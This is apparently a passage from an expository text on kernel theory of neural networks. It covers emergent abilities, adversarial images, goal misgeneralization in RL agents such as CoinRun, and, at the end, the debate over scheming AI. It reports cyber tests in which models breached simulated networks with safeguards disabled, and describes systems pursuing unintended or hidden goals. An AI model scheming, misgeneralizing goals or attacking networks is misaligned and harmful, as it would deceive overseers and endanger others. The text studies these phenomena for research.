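If the target is purely quadratic, the first thousand examples teach the kernel very little, and the next 99,000 teach it almost everything.

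The survey *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) traces this "polynomial approximation barrier" to work by Ghorbani and colleagues. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) extends the barrier to a wide range of kernels and input distributions. Between some thresholds the error plateaus, and *Optimal Rate of Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions* (2023) shows that its rate improves only once the sample size passes the next threshold. The error can also rise and fall several times as the sample size grows. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (2022) predicts such curves exactly in the limit of many dimensions, and the predictions matched simulations in only 24 dimensions.

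These are steps only if we count examples in powers of d. In the table, the degree-2 share rises from 9% to 98% over a hundredfold increase in data, so someone adding a few examples at a time would see no jump.

### Sharp with respect to what?

Kernel theory has different implications for each kind of sudden change. An ability can appear suddenly as training continues, as the data set grows or as the model gets larger. An output can also change sharply as the input changes, which makes adversarial images possible.

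For *training time*, it makes a testable prediction. In the kernel regime with squared error and small steps, the training loss is a sum of decaying exponentials, which always falls fastest at the start. If the training loss stays flat and then drops, the kernel must have changed. Test accuracy is less informative, because it can jump under a fixed kernel as soon as the right answer's score overtakes the others. (A language model that changes abruptly during fine-tuning is also a case of sharpness in training time.)

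The theory predicts the steps just described as training data increases, including where they occur. It is of little use for model scale, because neither the infinite-width results nor the finite-width bounds predict that an ability appears at a particular size. Larger models usually also train on more data, so a step caused by more data can look like one caused by model size.

### Abilities that appear in larger models

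The best-known claims about sudden abilities concern scale. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a definition that *Emergence* (2025) quotes. Typically, models perform at chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. The examples in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) include multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks.

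Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring can create the jump. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the score is the per-symbol accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per symbol | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column can rise steadily with scale while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues object to calling an ability unpredictable when a smoother measure would have predicted it, not to using all-or-nothing scores. These scores are often the ones that matter in practice, since an account number with one wrong digit is useless.

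The same paper describes a counterargument by Du and colleagues, who compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On certain tasks, an ability appeared only once the loss had fallen below a threshold, and the turning point remained under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in very small models too, so these jumps may not require scale. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the less dramatic explanation that larger models steadily get better at using examples in a prompt and, after suitable training, at following instructions.

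Modular arithmetic shows that scoring can't explain every jump. In Mallinar and colleagues' experiments, the test loss changed abruptly even though it is a continuous measure. The training loss was zero throughout, so it doesn't always show when an ability appears. But the abrupt change happened during training on a tiny task, which doesn't establish how often language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. The 2023 reply is right that scoring can create apparent jumps, but scoring probably doesn't explain all emergent abilities.

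A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which models try to break into simulated company networks, illustrates the difficulty. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for the institute's hardest network so far, with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

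Going from never to always looks like a jump in skill, but an end-to-end score can't establish that. Suppose the attack takes 30 steps and one failure ends it. A model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes 4% of its runs, and one that completes each step 99.5% of the time finishes 86%. Eleven successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, so a smooth improvement in every step could produce this result. The older model could equally have been good at 29 steps and incapable of one. Its score would be zero in that case too. (Real attacks allow retries, which changes the numbers but not the ambiguity.)

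Testing skills separately helps distinguish these explanations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on short, well-defined tasks and on multi-stage attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
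| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The older model already had most of the separate skills, and the largest gain was in combining them. This favors the smooth explanation but isn't decisive, because scores of 100% can't show further improvement and these skills were not the steps of AISI's test. AISI also saw the newer models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier networks, so some of the change may have been a new ability. Even if it was, successive models can differ in data and training methods as well as size, so the test can't show that scale caused the change.

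An all-or-nothing score also doesn't measure progress once models always succeed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have a success rate of 100%, but GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

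## Adversarial images: smooth functions that small changes can flip

An *adversarial image* is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for people to see, so that a classifier's output changes greatly. These images are unusual among off-distribution inputs because they lie very close to ordinary photographs, even though a camera would almost never produce them. As the altered MNIST digits showed, they are also an exception to the drift toward a default answer.

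A preference for smooth functions does not rule this out. A smooth function changes little over a short distance, but an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output of even a very smooth function.

### A linear function of 150,528 pixel values

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains d = 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of

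f(x) = w·x / √d,

where every weight in w is +1 or −1. This function is linear, so it doesn't oscillate at all. Moving an image by a distance r changes the output by at most r, so the slope never exceeds 1. If the pixel values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the output typically has a size of about 1.

Raising every pixel with weight +1 by 0.01 and lowering every pixel with weight −1 by 0.01 increases the output by 0.01√d ≈ 3.9, which turns an output of −1 into 2.9. If the changes have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the output moves by only about 0.01.

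Even with a slope of 1, a relatively small change can flip the output's sign, because images are long vectors. A typical image has length √d ≈ 388, so the harmful change, of length 3.9, is only 1% of the image. Robustness depends on the slope relative to the size of the output. If the output has size m and the slope is at most L, no change shorter than m/L can flip the sign. For an output of 1 and a slope of at most 1, this rules out a flip only for changes of up to about 0.0026 per pixel.

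A function with the same slope can also be very robust. Suppose all the weights are +1 and the two classes are bright and dark pictures, with average pixel values of 0.5 and −0.5. The outputs are about 194 and −194, and flipping the sign of either would require changing the pixels by 0.5 on average.

### Random and lazily trained networks

Networks with random weights resemble the fragile linear function. The output of a ReLU network without biases is exactly g·x, where g is the gradient with respect to the pixels. With random weights, g points in a random direction, so the output is typically about |g||x|/√d. Moving the image by roughly |x|/√d against the gradient should flip the sign, as long as the gradient doesn't shrink or turn much along the way. For the photograph, that distance is 0.26% of |x|.

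ReLU units switch on and off as the input moves, so the condition on the gradient needs a proof. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that moving the input about this far can flip the output's sign for most random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, needed only a fixed depth and a narrowest layer that isn't extremely narrow compared with the widest. They showed that such networks are almost linear around a given input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends the result to convolutional networks.

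The condition on depth is necessary, because Bartlett and colleagues also proved that some very deep random networks compute an almost constant function, which rules out adversarial inputs. Their theorems exclude exponentially wide networks, so they do not apply to the infinite-width limit.

An untrained network's answers are arbitrary, so these results matter only if the sensitivity survives training. It does in the kernel regime. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that wide networks guaranteed to perform well on average remain vulnerable to a change found with a single gradient step. Daniely and Schacham also trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones, using images scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 digits they tested, they found a change only a few units long that flipped the answer.

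Fitting noise can make a model fragile without much effect on its average error. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) studies this effect in linear models and networks in the kernel regime. For example, consider linear regression with 10,000 input coordinates, each with variance 1/10,000, so that inputs have length about 1. Suppose the 100 training labels are pure noise, +1 or −1, so the best prediction is always 0. The smallest weight vector that fits every label has length about 10. On a new input, the model's output is typically only 0.1 away from 0, but moving that input by a tenth of its length in the worst direction changes the output by 1, which is the size of a training label.

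### Calculating the harmful change before training

In the kernel regime, the direction in pixel space that will change the trained network's output fastest can be computed before training, from the gradient of the kernel formula with respect to the pixels. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested whether images altered in this direction fool real networks.

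They trained two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units on MNIST and on the car and airplane images in CIFAR-10. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10. The kernel's gradients closely matched those of the networks throughout training. Images built from the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as images built from the trained networks, eventually to 0%.

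This is a much more demanding test than comparing outputs on ordinary images, and the kernel passed it. But Tsilivis and Kempe chose conditions that suit the theory. They used wide networks and small learning rates, and trained only the first layer. They also subtracted each network's initial output when comparing gradients, which removes the random part of the formula. Networks with different random seeds had nearly the same gradients, so the same adversarial image would probably fool a whole ensemble of them, and the ensemble would give little warning.

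The forecast failed for a network that learns features. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, built adversarial images from the initial NTK of ResNet-18. These images did not fool the fully trained network at all, but images built from the NTK after some training did. The kernel therefore has to adapt to the data before it is useful for finding this network's weak points.

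### Which patterns are fragile

For the linear kernel, a pattern's eigenvalue is proportional to the variance v of the training images along its direction, and its slope is 1/√v. Training fits the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. These also have the smallest slopes, so a small change to an image changes their values least.

Tsilivis and Kempe found roughly the same relation for the NTKs of fully connected and convolutional networks. They split the kernel's prediction into a sum with one term for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix, then tested each term separately as a classifier. Terms with the largest eigenvalues tended to keep some accuracy on altered images. Many others beat chance on ordinary images but lost nearly all their accuracy on altered ones. These terms looked like random noise to people. This helps explain why robustness can fall during training while ordinary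 accuracy rises.

Discarding the fragile terms was not enough to make a good robust classifier. It helped somewhat with cars and airplanes, but on the ten digits Tsilivis and Kempe could not reach useful accuracy without giving up robustness.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the data instead. They argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that tiny changes can reverse. Suppose, for the earlier linear function f, that one class has a pixel average of +0.01 wherever the weight is +1 and −0.01 wherever it is −1, and the other class has the opposite averages. Then f is right 99.995% of the time, although nobody would see the difference between the classes. Changing every pixel by 0.02 turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, so no classifier could resist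 that change without losing accuracy.

The sensitivity in this example comes from a true regularity, while in the regression on random labels it came from memorized noise. Ilyas and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these causes. They altered training images slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned them to a different class, then labeled them with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person. If the alterations exploited only the first classifier's noise, a new classifier trained on these images should learn nothing useful about ordinary photographs.

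| Labels of the training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence because the visible content of each picture there consistently points to the wrong class. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile patterns are not the only cause of adversarial images, since Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier learns nothing useful.

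*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these patterns are. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), later work found that they help in ordinary training with labels but do poorly in training without labels and in transfer to other tasks. This finding limits how widely the patterns are useful, but a classifier trained for one task can still rely on them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another.

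The kernel explanation and the one by Ilyas and colleagues are compatible. The data determine which patterns predict the label, and the kernel determines how soon and how strongly the network uses them.

### How many parameters a smooth fit takes

Fitting n labels normally takes about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input coordinates. If a model with p parameters fits the training labels more closely than their noise level, its slope must somewhere reach at least about

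√(nd/p).

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit. To keep the slope near 1, p has to be about nd.

The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that any one of them fits the data. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the inputs have length about 1. When the input dimension d is large, a function with slope at most L is almost constant over most inputs. It therefore can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. Up to constants, the rarer value has probability at most exp(−d/L²), so the chance of fitting all n labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

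For n = 100 and d = p = 10,000, the formula gives a slope of 10, which matches the length of the weight vector in the regression on random labels.

The law depends on several assumptions:

- Functions with a bounded slope must be almost constant over most inputs, a property called *isoperimetry*. It holds for Gaussian inputs and for points spread evenly over a sphere, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
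- The model's output must vary smoothly with its parameters, which can't be astronomically large.
- The labels must contain noise, and the model must fit part of it. Without noise, a small smooth model might fit perfectly. Stopping training before the model fits the noise also avoids the conclusion.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the first assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to models with several outputs and to training examples that depend on one another.

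Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a robust classifier should be simpler or more complex than a fragile one. The law suggests that it can be both, since its function is smoother but takes more parameters to represent.

A large model may have enough parameters for a smooth fit, but training won't necessarily find one. The slope required by the law falls to zero as p grows without limit, yet the kernels of infinitely wide networks in Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments were still easy to fool.

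Bubeck and Sellke also give an estimate for ImageNet, which they call highly speculative. ImageNet has 1.4 × 10⁷ images with about 2 × 10⁵ pixel values each, but the values are strongly related, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller. If it is about 100 times smaller, a robust model needs at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robust models of the time. But they also cite an estimate of only 40 effective dimensions, which would reduce nd to 5.6 × 10⁸, a parameter count those models already had. The law therefore gives good reason to expect larger models to help, but it can't reliably predict how large they must be.

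### What adversarial training does to the kernel

The most common defense is *adversarial training*, which alters the training images at each step to increase the current loss, then trains on the altered images. Loo and colleagues tested whether it makes the kernel itself robust. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, froze its empirical NTK and trained a new classifier with that fixed kernel, starting from zero and using only unaltered images. They then altered the test images by up to 4/255 per pixel.

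| Source of the frozen kernel | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34% | 0% |
| Network after standard training | 85% | 41% |
| Network after adversarial training | 80% | 55% |

The new classifier was trained only on unaltered images, so the robustness in the last row comes from the kernel. The adversarially trained network itself scored 82% and 52%. Under both kinds of training, the kernel changed mainly in the first 30 epochs, but the final kernels were different.

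The 41% in the middle row is surprising because the network that supplied the kernel had almost no robustness. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network's predictions still depended heavily on the less robust kernels of early training. They reached 76% by applying adversarial training to a classifier with this frozen kernel. That figure may be too high, because they used only one method of altering images, designed for ordinary networks, and a method suited to frozen kernels might lower it considerably.

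Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the kernel during adversarial training. Its direction changed faster than in standard training, and it grew much less and settled sooner. It also put more of its weight on the 20 largest eigenvalues, where they had found the robust patterns. Loo and colleagues, using a different measure and network, found that adversarial training spread the weight over more eigenvectors. Adversarial training clearly changes the kernel, but these results don't establish that it works by concentrating weight on a few robust patterns.

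### The best robust classifiers

*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same collection of attacks and invites outsiders to try stronger ones. Its top CIFAR-10 model, published in 2024 and trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% when an attack may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The best model for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, dates from 2023 and scores 75.22% on ordinary images and 42.66% under attack.

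Changes that people would barely notice thus turn even the best CIFAR-10 model's answer from right to wrong on about one image in five. The leading entries are two or three years old, so either progress on this test has slowed or fewer researchers are submitting models.

Robust accuracy is also an upper estimate, because a better search for adversarial images can only lower it. The second CIFAR-10 model on the list scored 75.28% on the standard tests but 73.10% against an attack adapted to its design.

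### Average-case and worst-case prediction

The formula for average error in the digit experiment weights each input by how often it occurs. Adversarial images practically never occur by chance, so they barely affect that average. In the linear example, the probability that random changes of 0.01 per pixel move the output by 1 or more is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. No amount of testing on noisy images would reveal the change of 3.9, but anyone who knows the weights can calculate it immediately. For a linear function, the worst change of a given length moves the output about √d times as much as a random one, or 388 times as much here.

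Accurate predictions of a network's output don't guarantee accurate predictions of its sensitivity. Adding 0.01 sin(1,000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. A kernel could therefore predict a network's outputs almost perfectly on ordinary images and still fail to predict its worst-case behavior, which is why Tsilivis and Kempe's comparison of gradients matters.

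When photographs change because of the weather or a new camera, the relevant prediction is usually the average over plausible new photographs. When a person or an optimization procedure searches for inputs that produce a particular output, the relevant prediction is the worst case over every input the search can reach. A worst-case prediction therefore has to specify which changes are allowed. The 73.71% on CIFAR-10 applies to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, with no guarantee for larger changes or for a rotated image.

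## A game agent and its coin: which goal the prior selects

In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. If two goals call for the same actions throughout training, the reward cannot distinguish them, and the network's built-in biases determine which one the agent follows when the goals later call for different actions. If the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal, the failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The unfamiliar inputs here are game levels with objects in new places and situations the agent creates by its own actions.

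### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

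In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that kept moving right and jumping at random got it in 55.50%, because the path to the end of the level often passes through the coin. They think the trained agent's small advantage comes from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also trained an agent on CoinRun and found that it earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent unable to see it would, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

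"Run to the end" is only one description of what the agent learned. It could also have learned to approach the wall or to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going in all 114 cases.

The network has a second output, the *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps to train the choice of actions. The critic's estimate was high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and highest when the agent touched the wall. So the two outputs relied on different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained on the same levels. This is probably because "move right" was nearly always the correct action, so the agent could choose actions without a landmark, whereas future reward depends on how close the end is. A forecast therefore has to specify which output it is about.

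### Skill without the intended goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by a system's behavior, without requiring the network to represent a goal internally. A system is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little more training or a suitable prompt would make it do the task well there. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it does well at that goal without such help. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended goal, but its behavior is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one.

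One example from Shah and colleagues shows why they include the condition about capability. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around the obstacles, collected repeated penalties, and did much worse than an agent acting at random. The agent could observe its rewards, so it had the information needed to notice the mistake.

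As Shah and colleagues point out, the definition does not predict which goal an agent will learn. That depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, which kernel theory might help describe.

### Two cues that agree in training

Suppose the correct output is +1 or −1, and two cues u and v both equal it in every training example. The network receives them at different scales, as 3u and v. A linear model computes

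f = 3w₁u + w₂v,

so its kernel is 9uu' + vv'. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the training data perfectly. The smallest ones are w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, which means that the first cue supplies 90% of the output and the second 10%. When the cues conflict, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in favor of the first.

Gradient descent from zero weights gives the same result. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the scale of its cue, and the output multiplies the weight by that scale again. A cue's contribution is therefore proportional to the square of its scale, and the ratio stays at nine to one throughout training.

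In CoinRun, the first cue corresponds to the direction of the level's end and the second to the direction of the coin. Both point right until the agent passes the coin. After that they conflict, and with these scales the output is 0.8 in favor of continuing right. Nobody has measured the scales in CoinRun, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. But they fit an agent that usually runs past the coin, often picks it up on the way, and is at most slightly influenced by it.

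The mechanism also applies to *shortcuts* in image classification, where a network relies on an easy cue that merely accompanies the right answer. Shah and colleagues list several, including a classifier that labelled any photograph containing snow as a wolf, after training on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. Snow fills much of a picture and looks much the same everywhere, so it is plausibly a large-scale cue in kernel terms. The smallest-norm solution divides the output between cues by their scale, regardless of whether they are relevant to the label.

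### A few levels with a moved coin

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that more randomization reduced it further. The two-cue model shows how so few examples can be enough. If the data include even one example where the cues conflict and the label follows the second, only one solution fits all the data, and it gives the first cue no weight.

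Reaching that solution takes time, though. When 2% of the examples conflict, gradient descent on the average squared error fits the ordinary examples to within 5% by time 0.38 (step size × number of steps), but the output on the conflicting examples has the wrong sign until time 8.1. When 0.1% conflict, that takes until time 163. In both cases, someone who stopped training when the score on ordinary examples looked good would get an agent with the wrong goal.

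Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a more general version of this warning. They call a level *distinguishing* if some behavior that is best for the wrong goal does badly at the intended one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level. If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best may return it. If 90% of the levels the agent meets after training are distinguishing, and it loses more than 0.5 in each, its average score falls more than 0.45 below the best possible. The theorem does not give the probability that training returns such an agent.

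Their remedy is to change which levels the agent sees. The *regret* in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward the agent earns. If an adversary keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret, an agent that ignores the coin will meet more and more levels with a moved coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its score is within the same margin of the best score under every distribution of these levels. The proof assumes that the agent can tell which level it is in, so that an ideal agent would have no regret in any level.

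In their experiments with simple mazes, regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization than training on a fixed mix of levels, though not in every case. The guarantee also requires levels that distinguish the two goals, and someone must be able to generate those levels and reward them correctly. This is easy for coins in a simulator, but much harder when nobody knows how the two goals differ.

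Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Aligned AI, tried to do without rewards from the new levels. Their algorithm compared unlabeled images from 50 new levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person looked at an image typical of each and picked the coin. After further training on this reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice between them, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard to judge how well it would find the right candidates in a less obvious case.

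### Which cue is the strong one?

The two-cue calculation gives a forecast only if we know the scales, and experiments suggest that these vary even between similar tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, so color influenced its choice more than shape did.

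In a larger study, also in mazes, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency, with shape usually mattering more than color (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*). They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects. Then they offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, some with colors or shapes it had never seen. A cross was the strongest cue and black the weakest.

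Both results are compatible with the kernel account, because the scale of a cue depends on how the objects look and on the network that processes them. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the theory cannot predict either result unless someone first measures the scales.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and predicted that the agent would reach the higher-scoring object more often. This was correct for 89.7% of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores. Training did not require this consistency, since most agents had trained with only one object at a time.

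Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the objects in the two stages shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the second object's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. In that case, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

A fixed kernel reproduces this pattern. In this example, shape has scale 3 and color has scale 1. The linear model is trained to output 1 for each object in turn, starting each stage from the previous stage's final weights. The table shows how much each feature adds to the output at the end.

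| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

After the first stage, the cross alone gives an output of 0.9. The second stage only has to add the remaining 0.1, and the cross accounts for most of that too. The final model favors whichever color came first, although both orders use the same two objects.

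Geometrically, each stage moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the new data. Brown and Young describe their predictive method in similar terms, as repeated projection onto hyperplanes. The method tracks a few hidden variables through training. It predicted the agents' preferences well, including for agents trained on kinds of sequence it had not been fitted to. But its constants come from the behavior of similar agents, so it does not predict preferences from the architecture and training data alone.

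### How an agent leads itself off distribution

An agent's action helps determine what it sees next, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph it receives. One unusual action can therefore lead the agent to an unusual situation, where its next action is even less predictable from training.

In CoinRun, for example, reaching the coin ends the level. The coin was always at the far end in training, so no training image could show the coin behind the agent or the end of the level without a coin. When the coin is moved, the agent runs past it and encounters both situations. Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent jumping against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

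An agent's success, like its errors, can take it into situations it rarely saw in training. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. They trained the agent on games of 25 steps, in which some monsters nearly always survived, so collecting shields was sensible throughout. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had seen boards without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on games of 200 steps.

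The length of a run matters even if each step carries little risk. If every step has a 1% chance of reaching a kind of situation that never occurred in training, the chance of reaching one is 22% after 25 steps and 87% after 200. Short tests can therefore miss a problem that is likely to appear in longer use.

An agent can also destroy the data that would have corrected it. In another game, the agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. It learned continuously, without restarts. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. When Shah and colleagues changed the rules so that an empty board stayed empty, the agent still removed every tree, and no further learning could bring them back.

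### Comparing the prior probability of two goals

A direct way to forecast the goal would be to ask which continuation the kernel makes more probable. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed this in 2022 with CoinRun as its motivating example. The post treats the network as a Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel. One lists the training inputs together with some test inputs and writes down the labels that each candidate continuation would give them. If y is the complete list of labels and K the kernel matrix for all the inputs, the log-probability of y before training is a constant minus

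½ yᵀK⁻¹y.

The continuation with the highest probability is the forecast.

Suppose the two cues, u and v, are both +1 in the only training example, which has label 1, and the test input has u = +1 and v = −1. The kernel matrix has 10 on the diagonal and 8 elsewhere. yᵀK⁻¹y is 0.11 if the test label follows u and 1 if it follows v. The label that follows u is therefore more probable, by odds of 1.6 to 1.

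These odds are less informative than they look because they depend on the kernel's overall scale. Dividing the kernel by 100 raises them to about 10¹⁹ to 1 but leaves the kernel regression prediction at 0.8. For a single test input, the method only ranks labels by their distance from that prediction. It is more useful with many test inputs, where it can compare whole patterns of behavior.

In the comments on the post, a co-author describes training a three-layer network on five points and checking whether the NTK gave high probability to the network's outputs between them. At one point the most probable value was far above the network's output, and at another it was on the wrong side. The co-author could not explain this and suspected a mistake in the theory or the code.

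One possible cause of the mismatch is the random part of the kernel formula, which another comment mistakenly sets to zero in the limit of infinite width. It is unclear whether the random part is large enough to explain the mismatch.

The paper also reports a more basic limitation. Abstract concepts, such as whether a network is deceptive, were very hard to express in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions, and the paper concludes that the theory did not yet reveal much about alignment. However, the formula needs only labels that specify what an agent with a given goal would do on each test input, so nobody has to translate the goal into eigenfunctions. These labels are easy to write for "go back to the coin" but hard to write for deception, because a deceptive agent could behave in countless ways, and the probability of deception is the sum of the probabilities of all of them.

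The proposal is also subject to the restrictions of the kernel regime. If the labels change the kernel during training, as they did in modular addition, the initial kernel may rank the continuations wrongly. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the agent's behavior determines which inputs it trains on.

### Counting the possible goals

CoinRun has two obvious candidate goals, but a more capable system might have a vast number. Researchers disagree about whether this makes *scheming* likely, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, described a *counting argument* for expecting it. A system that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behavior in training would serve them all. There are "more" schemers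 in this sense, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would rule out successful learning of any kind. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so almost every function that fits the 992 examples is wrong nearly everywhere else. Networks can represent these bad functions, since other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities provides no evidence unless we have a reason to treat them as equally likely, and they put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

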